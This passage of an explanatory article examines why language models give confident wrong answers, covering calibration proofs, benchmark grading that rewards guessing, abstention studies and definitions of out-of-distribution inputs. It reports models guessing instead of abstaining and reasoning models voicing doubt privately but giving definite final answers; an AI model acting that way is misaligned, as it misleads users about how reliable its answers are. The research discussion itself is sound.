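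Some models often give the same answer even with randomness switched on. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78% of cases. It chose A every time when told to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, although it could state the right proportions when asked. Fine-tuning made this mismatch worse. In one family of open models, the gap between the requested and actual distributions grew at every stage of training after the first, from 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

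Jang and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Kirchhof and colleagues, who found that sampling worked and description did not, but the tasks were different. Jang and colleagues asked for a distribution that was stated in the prompt or that described a human population, while Kirchhof and colleagues asked models to describe the spread of their own answers. Picking a random number is also unlike trying to recall a birthday. The result is only indirect evidence about factual questions, but it is a reason not to treat five identical answers as proof that a model has learned the answer.

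### How fluent text dilutes doubt

A program that can read the token probabilities has more information than a reader does, but those probabilities don't measure how reliable an answer is. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) points out that many sequences can express the same conclusion. "3 July" and "July 3" are the same answer, but each gets only part of that answer's probability.

Predictable filler also lowers the perplexity of a blindly guessed birthday, as the earlier example showed, and the effect grows with the length of the answer. If the month and day again have probabilities of 1/12 and 1/30, and every other token has 0.95, then for an answer of T tokens:

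perplexity = exp( [ln 12 + ln 30 + (T − 2) × ln(1/0.95)] / T )

By contrast, a model that has learned the date but could begin its answer in four equally natural ways would assign its first token a probability of 0.25 and each later token 0.95.

| Answer | Tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guess, brief | 6 | 2.8 |
| Blind guess in a fluent paragraph | 40 | 1.2 |
| Known date, brief | 6 | 1.3 |

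The two guesses are equally uninformed, but the long one has a lower perplexity than the date the model knows, so any threshold that flagged the long guess would also flag the known date. Going back to the probability of the whole sequence reverses the bias, in favor of short answers. The short guess has a probability of about 1 in 440, while a 200-token answer with every token at 0.95 has a probability of about 1 in 29,000, even if everything in it is true.

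Real text shows the same tendency. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that tokens late in a response get higher probabilities. After the 20th token, the average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) found that even uncertainty scores designed to correct for length were still biased by it in translation, summarisation and question answering.

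Irrelevant tokens can also inflate an uncertainty score. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023) gives an example in which the word "of" contributes a very large share of an answer's measured uncertainty. In the birthday example, the doubt is clear at two tokens, the month and the day. A useful score has to give those tokens more weight, but a plain average weights all tokens equally.

### How later text builds on a guess

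The text after a guess can dilute the doubt and also make the guess more convincing. If a model invents a birth date of 3 July in a biography and then adds the person's star sign, it will almost certainly write "Cancer". The date justifies the model's confidence in that word, but to a reader the extra detail makes the invented date look better supported.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with false claims. When asked separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Many of the false claims therefore arose because the model had already given a wrong answer, not because it lacked the relevant knowledge.

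Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect in longer responses from the Qwen3 family of open models. In the smallest model, a claim that followed an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported as one that followed a supported claim. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. The comparison used only responses that contained both kinds of claim, which helps rule out the explanation that some topics are harder.

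The paper presents this as evidence that bigger models are less reliable, but its figures also support a more favourable reading. As the models grew, the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%. Multiplying by the ratios shows that the chance after an unsupported claim also fell, from about 80% to about 50%. The larger model was therefore more accurate even after an error, although an error made more difference to what followed.

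Neighbouring claims may also be equally obscure, so the ratios don't prove that one error causes the next. Chakrabarti tried to test this by adjusting the model's token probabilities between a false claim and the following one. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors, but the adjustment relied on comparisons with a stronger model, so outside information may have contributed to the improvement.

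In the same experiments, the warning could be brief. The spread of the model's next-token probabilities jumped when a false claim began, then fell halfway back within one token. Its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to fall halfway back. The model's own probabilities could look normal again by the time the next claim began.

### Confident classifiers and broken generators

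Classifiers do not always become less confident on strange inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a common type of network can become almost certain about inputs far from its training data. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function within each. If we multiply an input by an ever larger number α, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to α. Softmax turns large gaps into near certainty. With two classes and a gap of 0.1α, the top probability is 52% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 100. Under a mild condition, this happens for almost any starting input.

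The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel brightness has a maximum. In practice, that maximum gave little protection. Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images until their classifiers were 99.9% confident, then brought the pixels back within the valid range. Depending on the dataset, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of these images.

Some doubt did show on less contrived inputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier had an average top probability of 95% on familiar photographs and 80% on pictures of house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.85 for telling them apart. But on noise images altered to make the classifier as confident as possible, the AUROC fell to 0.035, meaning the classifier was almost always more confident about these images than about the familiar photographs.

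Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the drift they described. Digits altered to fool a classifier produced larger features than normal digits, and the predictions moved away from the best constant. Speckled noise had a similar effect on a network that estimated age from faces, perhaps because the network treated the rough texture as wrinkles. Feature size therefore helps reconcile the two sets of results, because confidence falls when an unfamiliar input produces smaller features and can rise when it produces larger ones.

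In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) distinguish networks whose outputs converge on a constant from those whose outputs grow without limit. Their main example of unlimited growth is a network that predicts an unrestricted number and has no normalisation layers to keep its internal values within bounds. One such network learned to square numbers between −3 and 3. Given 200, it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Convergence is more likely when the input has many dimensions and softmax or normalisation limits the values. Softmax alone does not guarantee low confidence, since a bounded probability can still be close to 1, as the scaled noise images show.

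A language model applies softmax at every token and normally has normalisation layers, so it fits the description of a network that converges. Rocha and colleagues argue that convergence can be the more dangerous failure, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than a wildly wrong one. They did not test this on people, but a birthday in the usual format is a good example of a plausible default.

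Generators can also fail visibly if the shift is large enough. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, English and mathematical prompts had 123 and 198 times the perplexity of ordinary Classical Chinese prompts, so even a crude threshold would catch them. But the invented historical events had an average perplexity of 75, compared with 229 for the ordinary prompts, because they were written in standard historical phrases. Outputs can be visibly wrong too. Kang and colleagues note that models tend to produce nonsense when a query is unlike their fine-tuning data, and Whisper's endless repetitions are equally easy to spot.

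A single run of a classifier produces a probability for every answer it could give, and outside adversarial or extreme cases these probabilities usually give some warning of an error. If the classifier reports only its top label, the user doesn't see that warning, and it will call an airplane a cat with no more sign of doubt than a chatbot gives. A single run of a generator produces one answer, with token probabilities that mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. This difference matters most when a question has a familiar form but concerns an unfamiliar fact, because the text then gives the reader no other sign that the answer may be wrong.

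## Why models guess instead of abstaining

A model with no information about someone's birthday could write "I don't know", but it often writes a date instead. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to both pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that a model that does this well will produce some false statements, even if every statement in the text is true. Post-training is the later stages that turn this "base model" into an assistant. Developers could use those stages to teach abstention, but most of the tests they use to compare their models give no credit for abstaining.

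### From judging text to generating it

The proof links generating valid text to judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that writes only valid text has in effect rejected all the invalid alternatives, so generating should be at least as hard as judging. If statements about some kind of fact are hard to judge, a model should also make errors when generating them.

A set of plausible strings, such as every statement of the form "X's birthday is D", can be divided into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. The training distribution p gives probability only to valid strings. The base model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to strings in E, which is the chance that a string it generates is false.

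The same model can also act as a judge. It accepts a string as valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. The test for this judge takes half its strings from the training distribution and half at random from the errors. If err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share that the judge gets wrong, then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If A is the set of strings the judge accepts, δ is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to A and the total the training distribution assigns to it: δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|.

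The bound follows from counting the judge's two kinds of mistake, rejected valid strings and accepted errors:

2 · err_iiv = p(strings outside A) + |errors in A| / |E|

Every accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the second term is no larger than the model's chance of generating one of them. The first term exceeds the model's probability for strings outside A by at most δ. Those strings are either errors, which count towards err, or valid strings. At most |V| of them are valid, each with a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the valid strings contribute at most |V|/|E|. Adding these terms gives the bound.

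Suppose 100 people appear equally often in the training distribution, always with their birthdays. A model has learned 80 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of the other 20 people. "I don't know" also counts as valid for each person, so |V| is 200 and |E| is 36,400. Each learned birthday has a probability of 1/100, far above the cut-off of 1/36,400, while each date for an unlearned person has a probability of 1/36,500, just below it. The judge rejects the true birthdays of those 20 people, which make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The model and the training distribution both assign the accepted strings a total probability of 80%, so δ is zero. The bound is 20% − 0.5% = 19.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

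If the model instead writes "I don't know" for those 20 people, it makes no errors, although err_iiv is still 10%. The judge also accepts the 20 "I don't know" strings, so the model assigns the accepted strings a total probability of 100%, while the training distribution still assigns them 80%. This makes δ 20%, and the bound no longer rules out any error rate. The model avoids errors by departing from the training text, which always supplies a date.

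Pretraining tends to reduce that departure. The usual training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training text. If we multiply the model's probability for every string in A by a factor s and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1, the loss at s = 1 changes at a rate of p̂(A) − p(A), which is δ apart from its sign. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would therefore lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues conclude that δ should be small in any base model flexible enough to make this adjustment. They also reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of training with rewards.

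### Facts that appear once

How often the judge errs depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but one person's birthday reveals almost nothing about another's. Kalai and colleagues represent such "arbitrary facts" with a simple model in which each question has one right answer, and chance picks it independently of all the others. They then estimate the error rate from the singleton rate:

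sr = (questions that appear with an answer exactly once) / N

where N is the number of training examples. If the training data contain 1,000 birthday statements and 200 of them concern people who appear only once, the singleton rate is 20%. A calibrated base model should then get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The model may have memorised those 200 people's birthdays, but their number still indicates how many people are missing from the data altogether. If one of the 1,000 statements is removed at random, the chance that its subject doesn't appear in the other 999 is exactly 20%, because 200 of the statements are singletons. A new statement from the same source should have about the same chance of concerning someone absent from the data. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. When a question concerns an absent person, a calibrated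 model still supplies a date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

The full theorem adds correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 for birthdays. If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, a million training examples guarantee an error rate of only 7.7%, and 100 million guarantee 18.0%. With 1,000 examples the guarantee is empty, so the 20% above is an estimate. The theorem also has a more encouraging half. An efficient algorithm exists that produces a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, so for facts of this kind the bound is close to the best that calibration allows.

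Language models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many texts mention it, but they do badly on birthdays that appear only in a single obituary.

### Where the proof stops

The proof applies to calibrated base models, which almost nobody uses as assistants. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. Their counterexample is a system with a table of stored answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to any question it can't look up or calculate. It never hallucinates. The bound doesn't rule this out because the system's δ is large, as it was for the model that abstained on 20 people.

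The proof explains why the model gives a wrong date, but not why the error is silent. It is silent because the reader sees one sampled answer without the model's probabilities.

Real facts are also less arbitrary than the theorem assumes. Twins share a birthday, people called Noel are more likely than most to be born in late December, and a dissertation's title usually fits its author's field. A model that learns such patterns can do better than guessing blindly, so the singleton rate can overstate its errors. But the theorem also assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods and that each fact can be written in only one way, and Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations where either assumption fails. Singletons are also hard to count on the web, because ten sites may copy the same obituary. The 20% example therefore illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast for any particular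 chatbot.

The general bound has little force when a question has few possible wrong answers. A true-or-false question has one valid answer and one error, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound subtracts a full 100 percentage points. For multiple-choice questions with C options and exactly one right answer, Kalai and colleagues prove a different result:

err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt

Here opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any judge built from that type of model can reach. The paper's example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", the model can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" is correct, because "She" is too far back. If sentences about men and women are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

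In that case the information was available, but the model was too weak to use it. Better models can remove such errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spells words letter by letter and counts reliably. Reasoning would not, however, recover the birthday of a person who appears nowhere in the data.

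Distribution shift is another cause of errors, separate from the singleton argument. The theorem assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, so it predicts errors even without a shift. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the questions differ. They suggest that "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in training text and so may mislead some models. They also attribute errors to mistakes copied from the training text and to problems that are too hard to compute, such as decrypting a securely encrypted message. For such problems, "I don't know" is the only valid answer a model could reliably give.

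### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training can move a model away from imitation, so the pretraining bound can't explain why assistants still guess after post-training. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers test them. Most tests use binary grading, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining always scores 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever p is above zero, as on a school exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

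Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing. Model A abstains on the other 400. Model B guesses and gets 40 of them right. A ranking by accuracy puts B first, with 64% to A's 60%, although B gave 360 wrong answers and A gave none.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine used binary grading and gave no credit for abstaining. The nine cover science, mathematics, general reasoning, instruction following and software repair, and include GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The exception, WildBench, scores responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still place "I don't know" below a fair response that contains a hallucination. Several of the ten also use a language model as the grader, which may occasionally mark a wrong guess as correct.

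On this view, adding more hallucination tests won't solve the problem, because a model that learns to abstain would score higher on the new tests but lower on the many older ones that dominate the rankings.

The arithmetic is sound, but a survey of scoring rules can't show that those rules cause models to guess. That requires evidence about training, and a company can penalise false statements in training while still publishing binary benchmark scores. Kang and colleagues' experiments showed that rewards can teach one small model to guess, but not how much of a commercial model's guessing comes from rewards. Binary grading is also reasonable for some tasks. If automatic tests will catch a faulty software patch, a failed attempt does little harm, so trying is better than giving up.

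### Stated confidence targets

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to put the penalty for errors into the question itself. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper's text gives 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) At t = 0 the penalty disappears and the grading is binary again.

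This is Chow's rejection rule with a rejection cost of 1 − t. Exams such as India's engineering entrance test and earlier versions of the American SAT used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want AI benchmarks to state the threshold openly. Harsher penalties favor more cautious models, so if the penalty is unstated, developers can keep arguing about which one is fair. With a stated threshold, one model can in principle be best at every setting. Kalai and colleagues also want to build these thresholds into established benchmarks, so that models no longer lose points for abstaining on the tests where developers most want to score well.

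A confidence target helps only if the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be right. Apple's on-device model, with an average stated confidence of nearly 99% and an accuracy of about 30%, would answer almost every factual question even at t = 0.9. Its expected score would be 0.3 − 0.7 × 9, or −6 points per question. Kalai and colleagues call the ability to tell likely right answers from likely wrong ones behavioural calibration, and suggest testing for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different values of t. They leave open whether existing models have it.

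The scheme also allows only right, wrong and "I don't know" as outcomes. A biography with nine true claims and one false one doesn't fit neatly into any of these, and neither does a hedged answer or a request for clarification. Giving the model a search engine fills some gaps in its knowledge, but under binary grading, guessing still raises its expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

### Questions with missing information

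In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured how often models abstain when they should. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, the model is asked how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but isn't told the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. The researchers also made ordinary mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything except the final question. They counted any response that avoided a direct answer as abstention, including asking what the dog weighs.

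The study's main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of famous unknowns to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference, with Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters having nearly the same average recall. Higher accuracy didn't reliably help either, since more accurate models abstained more on incomplete arithmetic problems but less on questions whose answers had changed since their training.

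Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, with the ordinary versions of the same models. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning versions, and it fell even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of such training. The reasoning models often made up missing information. Some expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite final answer, so anyone who read only the answer would miss the doubt. Allowing longer reasoning raised accuracy but generally reduced abstention further.

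They also compared versions of Tülu 3, an open family of models, from successive stages of post-training. Overall, post-training improved abstention relative to the base model, except on questions with missing context. But the final stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as right, reduced it. This drop, seen in an actual training process, is what Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading predicts, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

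The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models. Fine-tuning for reasoning also changes the text that a model learns from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards. A small language model was used to identify abstentions, with 88% accuracy on a sample labelled by people. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. A carefully written system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) increased abstention, so at least some of the failures came from the models' default behaviour.

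Most of these questions, unlike the birthday question, leave out information that anyone would need to answer them. A model can notice from the question alone that the dog's weight is missing and that the dose can't be calculated without it. Kalai's birthday does have an answer, but a model can't tell from the question whether it has learned it. A model might therefore handle questions with missing information well and still fail on questions like the birthday one.

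### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience tests the second kind. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, asks models factual questions about business, health, law, software, science and the humanities, which they answer without tools such as web search. A model's net score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so a wrong answer carries the same penalty as under a confidence target of t = 0.5. When the test first appeared, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only 4 of 40 models scored above zero, with Gemini 3 Pro the highest at 13. By late October 2026 the top score was 54.

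Artificial Analysis (2026) released a revised version, v1.1, in October 2026. It dropped questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

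wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Leaving aside partly right answers, the hallucination rate is wrong / (wrong + abstained). It measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on the questions it didn't get right, which is different from the share of all its answers that are wrong. If one model gets 90 out of 100 questions right, gets 9 wrong and abstains on 1, its hallucination rate is 9/10, or 90%. If a second model gets 20 right, gets 16 wrong and abstains on 64, its rate is only 16/80, or 20%, even though it gives nearly twice as many wrong answers.

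The leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The other figures for three of these models can be calculated from the published rates, accuracies and net scores. The table also shows what each would score if wrong answers lost 3 or 9 points instead of 1.

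| Measure | Opus 5.5 | Carbon | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, % of all questions | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| Wrong, % of all questions | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| Abstained or partly right, % | 17 | 37 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate, % | 50 | 11 | 4 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 13 | 44 | 42 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −91 | 16 | 29 |

Opus 5.5 ranks first on accuracy alone, Carbon ranks first with a penalty of 1 or 3 points per error, and Argon ranks first with a penalty of 9. The best model therefore depends on the size of the penalty, which is the problem Kalai and colleagues describe with unstated thresholds. However, the harsher penalties were not in force when the models answered, and a model told that it would lose 9 points for each error might abstain more.

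A model's hallucination rate can rise without the model giving more wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 59%, up from 50% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a model gets 65% of questions right, gets 17.5% wrong and abstains on the other 17.5%, for a rate of 50%. If it learns the answers to another 5% on which it used to abstain, it gives the same number of wrong answers, but its rate rises to 17.5/30, or 58%. The published rates alone aren't enough to tell whether something like this happened with Astra.

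The measured rate also depends on the choice of questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a rate of 15% for that model on the old version of the test, compared with 4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed. This is possibly because the old version sometimes marked good answers as wrong when the question was faulty, which would most affect the rate of a model that made few real errors. Small differences between low rates therefore deserve little attention, but the difference between 4% and 59% is too large for faulty questions to explain.

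### Whether guessing is unavoidable

Such a wide spread is evidence against the idea that language models must guess when they lack a fact. It is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' proof, which applies to models before post-training. Rates have also changed quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% on the old version of the test, compared with 92% for its predecessor, though its accuracy was only modestly higher. This suggests that the developer's choices strongly influence how often a model guesses.

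A low rate by itself is easy to achieve, since a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. On the old version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which is tiny by current standards. Argon's result is more impressive because the model also answered 48% of the questions correctly.

Argon can't have done this by abstaining at random. A model that abstains at random is as accurate on the questions it answers as it would be on the whole test. Leaving aside partly right answers, Argon was right on about 96% of the questions it answered. If it had abstained at random, it could have answered about 96% of the whole test correctly, but the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis lists is 68%. Argon must have had some usable indication of which answers it was likely to get right. The stated confidence of the small models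 in Pandey and colleagues' audit gave no such indication.

Abstaining may still mean losing some correct answers. Carbon got about 7 percentage points fewer questions right than Opus 5.5 and about 13 points fewer wrong. If the two models had the same knowledge and differed only in caution, a little over a third of the extra answers that Opus gave would have been right. Those answers might be useful to someone looking for leads to check, but someone who can't check them would be better off without them. However, the two models were trained by different companies on different data, so some of the gap in correct answers may come from differences in knowledge rather than caution.

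The incentives in public rankings have begun to change slightly. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and a low hallucination rate for 5%. With these weights, a model that gets half the questions right and abstains on the rest gains from answering one more only if that answer is more than 50% likely to be right. For a separate index, Artificial Analysis also runs the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline.

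Of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's main Index, only AA-Omniscience has listed scoring rules that explicitly distinguish a wrong answer from no answer. A model that cut its hallucination rate from 59% to 4% at the same accuracy would gain 2.75 points in its overall score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and took second place in the Index despite its higher hallucination rate.

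## What "out of distribution" means for a text generator

Artificial Analysis can count the wrong answers on AA-Omniscience because it has the correct ones, but a deployed chatbot has to decide whether to answer before anyone has checked. One common proposal is to have the chatbot abstain when the input is unlike its training data. However, "unlike the training data" is harder to define usefully for a chatbot than for a classifier of cats and dogs.

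### A density threshold for the web

In symbols, the density definition that Hofmann and colleagues use is

O = { x : p(x) < ε }

where p is the training distribution and ε is the threshold. For the BBC summariser, a cooking recipe falls below any sensible threshold. A model trained on much of the web has seen many recipes. If they make up a share w of its training text, then

p(x) ≥ w × p_recipe(x)

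where p_recipe is the distribution of recipes alone. Suppose w is 1 in 1,000 and each token of a typical recipe has a probability of 1/10. A 200-token recipe then has a probability of 10^−200 among recipes and at least 10^−203 in the whole mixture, which on this scale is almost the same. The same reasoning applies to chat logs, legal contracts and misspelt forum posts, so few kinds of text are far from everything on the web.

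A fixed threshold also favors short texts. Twenty random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 might have a probability of about 10^−100, so any ε low enough to accept the recipe would also accept this gibberish. Practical scores correct for length, but predictable filler can then hide the unusual part of a text.

Most developers of leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check how common a given kind of input was. It is also unclear which training data should define the distribution, since contracts, for example, may be common in pretraining text but rare among the requests used for fine-tuning.

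*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs "blurry" for models trained at this scale. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) gets a clean boundary by training a small model from scratch on stories written by GPT-4, which contain almost no typos. The researchers then added one typo to each of a chosen share of words, so the misspelt words were OOD by construction, which they would not be for a model trained on the web, where typos are normal.

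### OODBench

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for a definition of "out of distribution" (OOD) that would work for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, even when their training data are secret. They replaced density with a measure of how strongly an image suggests an object. An object in a photograph counts as OOD if it has little to do with the main subject, such as a cup behind a dog, or if it appears in an unusual form.

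To find such objects automatically, they used CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that score how well a caption matches an image. This kind of model learns by picking the right caption c for an image x from several candidates. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a candidate is the right one is proportional to p(c | x) / p(c). The model computes its own probabilities by applying a softmax to its scores, f(x, c) / τ, where τ is a constant. If training has worked perfectly, the two sets of probabilities agree, so

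f(x, c) = τ × log [ p(c | x) / p(c) ] + b(x)

where b(x) depends only on the image. The score is therefore high when the image makes the caption much more likely than usual. If "cup" gets a low score for a photograph that contains a cup, the image offers little evidence for it.

Lin and colleagues flagged an object if its score fell below a threshold or if another category outscored it. Objects flagged by both models went into a hard set, and those flagged by only one went into a simple set. Together the sets contain about 40,000 yes-or-no samples, drawn from everyday photographs and street scenes. Each object gets two questions with opposite answers, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. The table gives percent accuracy for four of the ten models tested, which are now several generations old.

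| Model | Familiar | Simple OOD | Hard OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |

These drops show that the objects are hard to recognise. To show that they are also OOD, Lin and colleagues examined 50 open models with published training data. All 50 had trained on images from COCO, a standard photograph collection. The benchmark uses a different part of COCO, so the researchers applied the same flagging rule to the training part and checked whether any caption, dialogue or other annotation in a model's data mentioned the flagged object. They counted the set as OOD for a model if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the overlap was at most 5%. The set was OOD for 49 of the 50 models under this rule, but for only 27 when the limit was 2%.

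However, the models had trained on these images, but the accompanying text didn't mention the cup. OODBench therefore tests models on objects missing from the training text, not on inputs that are unfamiliar under the density definition, since a training image is about as familiar as an input can be. The 50 models also come from only 14 families, and related models often share training data, so they are not 50 independent pieces of evidence.

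Lin and colleagues used accuracy to infer whether images were OOD for closed models, including GPT-4o and Gemini. Both models were significantly less accurate on the OOD set than on the familiar set, and the drops were similar to those of two open models. The researchers took this as a sign that the images were OOD for the closed models too. But familiar inputs can also be hard. To address this objection, Lin and colleagues tested a separate set of images that an object detector had trouble with. Accuracy on those images varied much more from model to model, and the hard and OOD sets shared only 206 of the benchmark's 5,079 COCO samples. These results show two kinds of difficulty, but they don't show that either lies outside GPT-4o's training distribution. Researchers who identify unfamiliar images by a model's errors also can't test whether unfamiliarity caused those errors.

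### Unfamiliar, unanswerable and wrong

Discussions of OOD inputs often run together three questions:

- Is the input unfamiliar? This depends on the input and the training distribution.
- Can the model answer it from what it has? This depends on what the model learned and on any documents or tools it can use.
- Is this particular output right? This depends on the output and the facts.

A score computed from the input alone can't show whether an output is right. If a model answers the same question ten times and gets it right six times, the input's score is the same for the six right answers and the four wrong ones.

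The earlier example of an obscure birthday involves an ordinary sentence about a fact the model doesn't have. A question about an invented person's birthday is just as ordinary, but there is no birthday to learn. In the experiments with a Classical Chinese model, prompts about invented events were even more predictable than ordinary prompts.

A question about who won last week's election may differ from thousands of training sentences only in its date, even though the answer depends on events after the training cutoff. If the model can identify its cutoff, it may be able to detect from the date that it can't answer.

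An altered riddle has the opposite problem. In the familiar version, the question is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, and they weigh the same. If "a pound of feathers" becomes "a kilogram of feathers", the question still contains everything needed to answer it. A model that still answers that they weigh the same fails because the input resembles its training data too closely.

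Finally, a model may have no trouble naming the capital of France even when every word of the request is misspelt in a way it has never encountered. The table sorts these cases, assuming that the model guesses or gives the stock answer where it can.

| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Einstein's birthday | Obscure birthday, invented person, recent election, altered riddle |
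| Unfamiliar input | Capital of France, badly misspelt | Question in a language the model barely knows |

Whether an input is out of distribution is debatable in some cases. A detector that looked for exact matches would flag the altered riddle as unfamiliar, because that sentence may never have appeared in training. It would also flag most sentences people write.

### Detecting and then abstaining

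Input filtering is meant to stop silent failures by detecting OOD inputs and abstaining on them. This works only if errors occur mainly on OOD inputs, a detector can find those inputs, and abstaining on them does little harm.

Models often get worse on unfamiliar inputs. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* reports that language models cope with mild shifts but can suddenly get worse when the text switches to another language or to highly specialised jargon. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that models answer fewer questions correctly when the questions are about people or things that rarely appear in the training data.

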